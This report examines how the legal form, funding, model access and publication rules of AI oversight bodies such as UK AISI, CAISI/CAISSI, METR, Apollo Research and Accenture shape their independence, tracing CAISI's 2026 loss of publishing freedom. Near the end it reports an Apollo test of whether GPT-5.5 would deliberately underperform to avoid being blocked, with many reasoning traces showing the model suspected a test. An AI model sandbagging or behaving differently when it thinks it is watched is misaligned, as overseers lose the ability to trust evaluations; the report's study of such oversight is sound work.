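# How the institutional form of an AI oversight body affects its perceived independence

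## What does it mean for a body that oversees AI to be independent?

An AI oversight body is an organisation, separate from the companies that develop AI systems, that tests, audits or reviews those systems or supervises those who do. Some of these bodies are part of governments, and others are non-profits or private firms. A legislature could also create a separate public body with its own board and revenue. Much of the debate about oversight bodies concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test these models before release, but they also earn money from releasing them, so others have reason to want an outside assessment. The value of that assessment depends on whether the body can examine the model properly and whether anyone has power over what it reports. The body's institutional form (its legal status, host, appointment rules, source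 of money and lines of reporting) affects both.

### Four kinds of oversight work

Bogen (2025) argued in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but misses real risks. To avoid this, at least four oversight jobs need separate names.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

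An audit is a comparison of what a company does with a stated expectation, according to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*. The expectation may come from a standard, a law or the company's own promises. An auditor may run few or no tests and work mainly from records, interviews and the developer's own safety claims. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, also distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both because the skills seem so different. Some organisations already do both, such as METR, a non-profit evaluator. In Buck's classification, METR generates facts when it tests for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed a report on sabotage risk by the developer Anthropic.

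Regulating means setting binding rules and acting against those who break them. Evaluators and auditors normally lack that power, and some authors think they should not have it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator's findings should be evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who then decide how to act on them.

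The fourth job is licensing the evaluators. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private expert body that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems. That authority, called the designation body, decides who qualifies and later reviews their work. California gave this task to a state agency in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a designation body should run no evaluations itself, since it would then be checking its own work.

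### Five questions about institutional form

A body's legal label, such as "agency" or "non-profit", is a weaker guide to its independence than it seems. If a developer funds one non-profit and a foundation funds another, the two can differ more from each other than either does from a government office. Five questions help identify these differences.

| Question | What the answer affects | An arrangement that leaves less room for pressure |
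|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the body? | Its legal home, staff systems, budget and place in a chain of command | A host outside the reporting line of whatever the body examines |
| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | What leaders risk by publishing bad news | Long fixed terms, more than one appointing party, removal only for stated causes |
| Who pays? | Whether the body survives a quarrel | Money that the payer cannot withhold because of a finding |
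| Who grants access? | What the body can test, how deeply and for how long | A right of access, with a neutral party to settle disputes |
| Who decides what is published? | Whether findings reach anyone who can act on them | Publication without anyone's approval, apart from agreed protection of secrets |

Political scientists have long asked the first three questions about ordinary regulators. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index that scores regulators higher for longer terms of office. The index also covers whether a single minister makes the appointment, whether anyone can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from and who controls staffing. *Democratic Oversight*, an essay on regulators for digital industries, groups much the same matters under leadership and financial independence. It adds operational independence, which means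 that the rest of the government can neither instruct the regulator nor reverse its decisions.

Access and publication need their own questions because AI evaluators often cannot compel either. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that each had some mechanism for obtaining confidential information, while outside scrutiny of AI products had none. A developer can show an evaluator only a model's inputs and outputs or give access to its internal workings, and this choice limits which questions the evaluator can answer. A non-disclosure agreement can then stop the evaluator from publishing the findings.

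An oversight body need not be as independent as possible on all five counts. If nobody can remove its leaders, cut its budget or overrule it, nobody can correct it. *Democratic Oversight* therefore pairs independence with accountability to legislatures, which hold hearings and control funds, and to courts, which can review whether an agency acted fairly and within its powers.

### Formal, actual and perceived independence

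Formal independence is the protection from interference that a law, charter or contract gives an oversight body. Actual independence is the extent to which the body reaches and publishes its findings without interference. Perceived independence is the extent to which a given audience believes the findings are free of interference. A body can have any one of these without the others.

A statute that makes a regulator formally independent does not guarantee that it will be independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European finance, telecoms and competition regulators that scored each on its formal independence and on its independence from politicians in daily work. The second score drew on signs such as how often officials moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, and how far politicians influenced the budget. Differences in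 formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence, and the slight positive slope was well within the range of chance. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was the reverse. Sixteen cases are too few to show that statutes make no difference, and none of these regulators oversaw AI.

Perceived independence also affects actual independence, because a body with a reputation for independence is politically harder to attack or interfere with. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) covers the national offices that audit government spending. Informal factors, such as working relationships, professional norms and trust, made up 58 per cent of the main factors that these offices said strengthened their independence. This figure is based on the offices' own accounts,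 so it does not establish cause and effect. OECD/IDI also observe that attempts to weaken an audit office often begin with attacks on its credibility.

Financial auditors use a related distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, and GAO's *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's standards for government audits, define it in nearly the same words. Independence in fact, or independence of mind, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that something had compromised that judgement. An auditor who owns shares in a client may judge its accounts fairly, but the shares still count against her under the appearance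 test because nobody else can inspect her state of mind.

Appearance in this technical sense is close to perceived independence but not identical to it. The reasonable and informed third party is an imaginary person who knows all the relevant facts and safeguards, while real audiences usually know far less. They may distrust a body that has excellent safeguards, or trust one because they don't know who funds it.

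### Independent of whom?

Independence is always relative to another party. In an example from GAO's standards, a legislature orders an audit of a government agency, and the auditor must be independent of the agency but need not be independent of the legislature. For bodies that oversee AI, independence from at least four parties matters.

An AI oversight body most obviously needs to be independent of the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an auditor whom another party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today belong in the third of these four grades. Raji and colleagues warn that a hired consultant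 can be called "third party" without being external in any strong sense. For frontier models, Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluation mostly happens when a developer opts in or commissions it, and that the result can "appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from a stronger system.

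Independence also means being free from pressure by the government of the day. GAO uses the term "structural threat" for the danger that an audit office's place within government will affect its work. The clearest example is an office that reports to the department it audits. Governments can also apply pressure less openly, by setting tight deadlines, cutting budgets or influencing promotions.

Funders and suppliers are a third possible source of influence. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as requiring freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever provides the means of testing. A foundation that owns no AI shares may still care more about some risks than others, which gives an evaluator hoping for another grant a reason to focus on those risks.

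The influence of evaluators' own professional circle is the hardest to see. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of experts that overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and they cite a warning that shared networks and schools of thought could produce an ideological "monoculture". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field also hold equity in frontier companies. Excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors, so the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule, under which anyone who holds such shares, or whose immediate family does, must recuse themselves. A similar problem arises when an evaluator uses one AI model to check another from the same family, because the two are likely to share blind spots.

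Capture is the steering of an oversight body toward the interests of those it oversees, or of another group with power over it. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, regulated industries have both the incentive and the resources to shape their regulators. Capture can happen without bribes or threats. Adan and colleagues draw on the idea of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's computers or models avoid findings that might lead the company to withdraw their access, even though no one has asked them to.

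Audiences weigh these four parties differently, so they can reach opposite views of the same body. For example, Buck describes how AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. Some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then found the project less credible. An outsider could reasonably have taken the same low score as a sign that the raters were not afraid of Google. Developers also want outside assessors to play a friendlier role than many critics have in mind. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims, build confidence in them and add expertise.

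Commentators are similarly divided over oversight bodies hosted by governments. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, wrote that governments will need an independent appraisal when the next AI scare arrives, and that London is for now the best place to conduct it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objected to an American government testing scheme and, judging by the title, to its secrecy in particular. The two views do not contradict each other, since they concern different countries and arrangements. Together they suggest that knowing a government hosts a body is not enough to predict whether people will trust it.

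### Three forms and a suspected trade-off

A government-hosted body is part of a ministry or agency, or answers to one. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) are the leading examples for frontier models. The host can supply public money, secure buildings and official standing. It can also reorganise the body or change its priorities. Law can limit the host's control. GAO's standards recognise safeguards such as placing auditors in a different branch of government from the office they audit, or preventing that office from abolishing them.

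A non-governmental body is a non-profit or a firm with its own legal identity. METR is one, as most IVOs would be. No minister can dismiss such a body's director, but it must raise its own money, and without legal authority it can test unreleased models only if developers agree to share them.

An independent special district is a US local government that state law permits for one limited purpose, such as supplying water or fighting fires. It has its own board and revenue, separate from the city and county around it. This form would appeal for AI oversight because the body would have public authority with no ministry above it, and no developer would control its income. However, its board and revenue would not by themselves give it access to developers.

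The forms thus differ in where a body gets its operational infrastructure, which is the money, staff, computing power, secure facilities, legal powers and model access it needs to work. This report examines a suspected trade-off, in which whoever supplies the infrastructure gains a means of influencing the body that uses it. Bogen described a version of this trade-off after sorting hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, writing that each approach "trades access for credibility".

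The most direct evidence comes from Adan and colleagues, who studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They separated authority over design (deciding what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, funding and model access). Where outsiders controlled the infrastructure and at least part of the design, the African participants whose independence the researchers could rate had little or none. Where Africans led the design but depended on others for infrastructure, their independence was partial. The African team held both kinds of authority in the only two projects that rated high for independence.

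In three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no documented record of running a model in any of the three. Scarce resources alone do not explain this pattern, since Canada is a rich country and may have chosen its role.

These findings support the hypothesis only in part. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so some of the link between infrastructure and independence is true by definition, as they acknowledge. They also treat a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. One of the two highly rated projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda, was funded by such a grant, and anyone who thinks donors influence evaluators who hope to have their grants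 renewed would rate it lower. Most importantly, the study records who held the resources but does not catalogue cases in which a supplier used them to change a finding.

Either of the hypothesis's two steps could fail. A supplier may gain no usable leverage if the law fixes the payment and guarantees the access. An audience may not think less of a body for its dependence, either because it doesn't know about the arrangement or because it thinks well of the supplier. However, having too little infrastructure also makes a body dependent, because it must take the developer's word for things. Evidence for the trade-off would be bodies that soften or withhold findings when a supplier objects, and audiences that trust them less on learning who the supplier is. Bodies that rely heavily on one supplier, publish findings against its interests and keep both their access and their reputation would be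 evidence against it.

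## What does a body gain and lose when a government hosts it?

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test frontier models in November 2023. In 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, kept publishing its findings, while the American one, CAISI, lost two directors and most of its public role.

### What a host can supply

A hosted body can be funded with public money, so it doesn't have to ask developers or donors for it. The amount depends on the host, and the two published comparisons of British and American funding disagree on the size of the gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

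The Associated Press put the British budget at eight times CAISI's, and Transformer put it at almost six times, mostly because they counted the American money differently. The Associated Press used CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer counted about $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, $80 million and a little under $90 million. The lower American figure is the better guide to lasting support, since the loan runs out.

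Governments also have more leverage than private evaluators when they negotiate access to models, even though neither institute can force a developer to hand one over. CAISI's parent agency signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements were voluntary, but other parts of the same government have powers that developers cannot ignore. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written by five Democratic senators, describes one example. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.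 The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that has seen this has good reason to cooperate when CAISI, the department's testing unit, asks for a model.

Links to security agencies are a third advantage, because much information about weapons and cyberattacks is secret. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, as Transformer reported. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the American centre's mission includes developing tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The evaluations it leads are unclassified.

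A government institute doesn't sell products or depend on clients, but its host department may have economic aims. The Commerce Department's main task is to promote growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department because that task could conflict with safety. CAISI's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which hosts UK AISI, also wants investment from AI companies and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

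UK AISI has used these advantages to test models and publish the results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a model from an American developer, and AISI has also released results on the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The developers choose what goes in those documents, so the lists are an imperfect measure of what either institute discovered.

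### What the law protects

Neither institute has much legal protection from its host. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has stronger powers over developers but is also part of a larger organisation.

| Body | Place in government | Access to models | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary | No statute of its own; ministers can change its remit |
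| CAISI, now CAISSI | A centre inside NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department | Voluntary | No statute sets out its present duties; the administration can change them |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's staff | The Commission can demand it and fine those who refuse | Legislation fixes the powers, but they belong to the Commission |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission request documents and evaluate a model, itself or through outside experts. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines. EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so no single country can order the AI Office to drop a case. The Office has no similar protection from the commissioners themselves, who are also responsible for industrial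 and trade policy.

British ministers can change UK AISI's name and focus without Parliament passing a law. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### How the American centre lost its public role

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, set it up in November 2023 after an executive order by President Joe Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). President Donald Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the institute survived.

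In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged, but some critics saw a tilt toward industry. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, noted that the new centre was to be industry's main contact in government, whereas the old institute's mission had included work with academics and civil society. Oduro dated the tension to before the Trump administration. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

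CAISI kept testing and publishing after its name changed. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported on a Chinese model from late 2025. The larger changes came in 2026.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

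In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources and was republished by Hindustan Times.

Trump signed that order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such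 a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies must consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. It also does not forbid anyone from publishing test results.

The Journal reported on 9 June that, in a separate instruction, Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some administration officials objected that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

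The export controls on Anthropic, imposed three days after that report, gave an early indication of CAISI's influence. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its new director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

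Members of both parties then questioned how the administration was treating the centre. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, mainly about the unexplained limits on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked which agencies evaluate risk, what CAISI's role is and whether independent experts can take part. Ten days later Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the changes of leadership. Fall had resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026), and NIST's director was running the centre temporarily.

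The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged a Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute about another Chinese model. However, Khanna cited news reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to study that subject and publish evaluations as appropriate. Political convenience, such as an exception for reports about foreign competitors, therefore does not fully explain what remained public.

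Outsiders also had little information about the government's wider testing scheme. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported new demands for answers.

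In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Apart from the new term, its list of duties is almost word for word the one in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (June 2025). The centre's written mandate therefore barely changed while it lost its directors and most of its freedom to publish.

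CAISSI's chain of command did change. On 12 October CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press said it had stopped publishing its research. No public report had shown a reversal by early December.

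### The case for secrecy and closer control

The administration's supporters have a serious argument for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. If developers knew the exact test tasks, they could train models to pass them, which would make the results less informative. The Journal reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to carry more weight in model evaluation. The request to stop publishing was tied to a period of implementation.

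These reasons better justify withholding details than publishing nothing. UK AISI releases findings about models' hacking skills while working closely with British security agencies, and CAISI joined the Kimi K3 assessment after the halt. Both examples show that an institute can describe a dangerous capability in general terms. The classified process in Executive Order 14409 also covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI's mission includes biological and chemical weapons and foreign influence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy organisation, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Toh said officials should explain these decisions in public.

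Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might also help the centre by bringing it prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to decisions about AI. The events of June support part of this argument, because CAISI's technical knowledge seems to have had little influence when the administration acted against Anthropic. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer regards the institute as more influential across government than CAISI.

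CAISSI's funding is less certain. Congress sets its budget, which the Associated Press still put at $10 million in November. The White House could ask for more but cannot appropriate it.

Prominence also has a drawback for a body whose findings are meant to reassure outsiders. A president can use advice the public never sees, but outsiders judging whether the president made a sound decision need findings that the president's staff cannot withhold. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but a halt to publication makes alteration harder to detect, so the critics' suspicion is difficult to confirm or dispel.

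Developers have viewed the centre more favourably. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and company representatives discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials. This suggests OpenAI trusted the centre's technical work. OpenAI may also have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security agencies that could delay its products, so its support is weak evidence that the centre was independent of industry.

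### Would writing CAISI into law help?

Congress has considered two proposals, both from before the name change. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI and its current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at the time. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The broader Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, make CAISI a separate part of the Commerce Department and have it license private evaluators. Transformer reported in July that a dispute over limiting state AI laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

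In September Obernolte, Trahan and eight other House members urged their leaders to take up AI legislation quickly, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to recess through the midterm elections.

A statute that merely established CAISI would give it some security, because the administration could no longer abolish it by reorganising a department. Staff might also be more willing to join a body with a settled future. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" applied to non-statutory documents, so with a statute CAISI might have kept its name.

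Such a law would have prevented few of the other events of 2026. The White House could still have dismissed Burns unless Congress had also limited the grounds for removing a director. Cairncross could still have asked for an end to public reports unless the law required the centre to publish them. A useful publication rule would set a deadline and let officials remove classified details, but require them to release a summary and state that they had withheld something. The law could also name whom the centre's director reports to, which would make an informal transfer to the White House harder.

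No federal official or developer currently has to listen to CAISI, and $100 million would not change that. To give CAISI more influence, Congress could also require the Commerce Department to obtain and respond to the centre's assessment before restricting a model. The five senators asked for a public statutory framework for evaluating models, with clear standards and a way for companies to challenge decisions. They mainly wanted predictability for developers and customers, but written standards would also make it easier to see when officials had ignored the technical evidence.

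Even a carefully drafted law would leave the president and Congress with informal means of pressure, such as slow appointments and small budgets. Gilardi and Maggetti reported a weak link between formal and practical independence among European regulators, which is a reason for caution about relying on legal protections. CAISI's experience suggests that a law's wording matters most where it covers the specific decisions a host would otherwise control.

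### Why the two institutes fared differently

UK AISI and CAISI have the same basic form, so government hosting cannot by itself explain why UK AISI kept publishing and CAISI largely stopped. It does explain how CAISI could change so quickly, because officials needed no vote in Congress to replace the director, take down a web page or halt the reports. British ministers could do much the same to UK AISI.

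Closeness to the head of government is not a sufficient explanation either, given Leung's two jobs. What each government has at stake may matter more. Most leading frontier developers are American, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China but also worries about what their models can do. A critical report by CAISI can therefore affect a domestic industry, a dispute between presidential advisers and a decision about export controls. The British government has less to lose when UK AISI finds a flaw in a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The removal of a former Anthropic researcher suggests that personal and political conflicts also played a part in Washington, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

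UK AISI gets nearly all its infrastructure, apart from the models, from one government, so its record is some evidence that depending on a single supplier does not always silence an oversight body. It is weaker evidence on whether the institute could publish findings that hurt that government. A harder test would be a critical report on an AI system that British ministers had bought for public services or promoted as a national success.

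## Can a non-governmental evaluator be impartial when developers grant its access?

The non-profit METR kept publishing through the months when CAISI published little. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes tests or reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in June, September, October and November 2026. No official could order METR to stop, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

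### What evaluators gain outside government

An evaluator outside government can hire whoever it likes and pay what its income allows. This freedom matters because experts are scarce. Barnes, who founded METR, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who follow the latest safety research closely and has to compete with developers to hire them.

A non-profit can also raise a lot of money quickly. METR gained about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while CAISI's allocation was $10 million a year. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so the gap in annual spending is probably smaller.

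Non-governmental evaluators can work for several governments at once. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, works with UK AISI and belongs to a consortium run by NIST. But METR is not wholly separate from governments, since UK AISI is one of its donors and the European contract provides a small part of its income. Its reach is also limited, since none of the five developers it lists as past partners is Chinese.

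In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wanted to extend this form into a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding. Hatheway considered CAISI too close to industry to be independent of it. Such a network would be hard to build because, according to the article, private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector.

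### Three ways of paying for evaluations

Evaluators outside government differ greatly in their legal form and in what they accept from developers.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Who pays for its evaluations | Other business with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donors | Receives free use of their models |
| Apollo Research | For-profit public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Generally the developer, at market rates | Sells safety tools to companies that build or use AI agents |
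| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Commercial consultancy | Anthropic | Runs a joint business group with Anthropic |

METR grew out of Barnes's decision to leave OpenAI in 2022. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. METR began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It had 20 employees when TIME profiled it and now lists 25 technical staff alone.

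METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's claim is therefore accurate about cash, but developers still supply something valuable that they could withdraw. METR acknowledged this problem in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), writing that free computing and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

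Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their users or developers, started in 2023 under the legal umbrella of a non-profit sponsor. Apollo Research (2024) reported after 18 months that its leaders spent much of their time raising money and still lacked large long-term funding commitments. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to its shareholders. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet.

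The new company took money from investors and reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. This director can object but cannot win a vote alone. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of refusing any payment that depends on an evaluation's result, keeping staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation, and turning down grants and investments from companies Apollo evaluates. The published summary predates the change of legal form and does not mention product sales. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring tools while Apollo was evaluating its models, Apollo could lose a customer over a harsh finding.

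Accenture has a much larger commercial interest. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consultancy in December 2025, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator with employee-like access. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. A consultancy of Accenture's size could survive losing one client more easily than a small non-profit could, but a quarrel with Anthropic would put more than the evaluation fee at risk.

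### How an evaluator gets access without a right to it

No American law currently requires developers to give outside evaluators access, although Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Evaluators usually have to negotiate for access. NPR quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and Apollo's first mission director, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

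Access starts with an invitation or an accepted proposal. The developer chooses the evaluator and the model, and it can decline without giving a reason. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against its wishes, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But outsiders cannot easily find out which companies have turned METR down on other occasions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because the answer reveals information by exclusion.

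The two sides then agree on confidentiality. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. Staff who comment on developers must use only public information. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also prevent a METR researcher who has seen something worrying from mentioning it in an interview.

Developers have good reason to be careful about what they share with a small organisation. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and that a sustained hacking campaign began targeting it in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

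The developer also decides how much of the model to show, which can change what a result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example. Apollo tested whether the model GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI had also given Apollo the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, and 52 per cent of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. If Apollo had seen only the answers, the result would have looked more reassuring.

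OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This guidance is technically sound, since a model tested with poor tools can look less capable than it is, but it still gives OpenAI some influence over the design of tests of its own models.

Developers often give outside evaluators little time. The non-profit SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.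 An evaluator that reports its findings honestly can still miss a danger if it has too little time.

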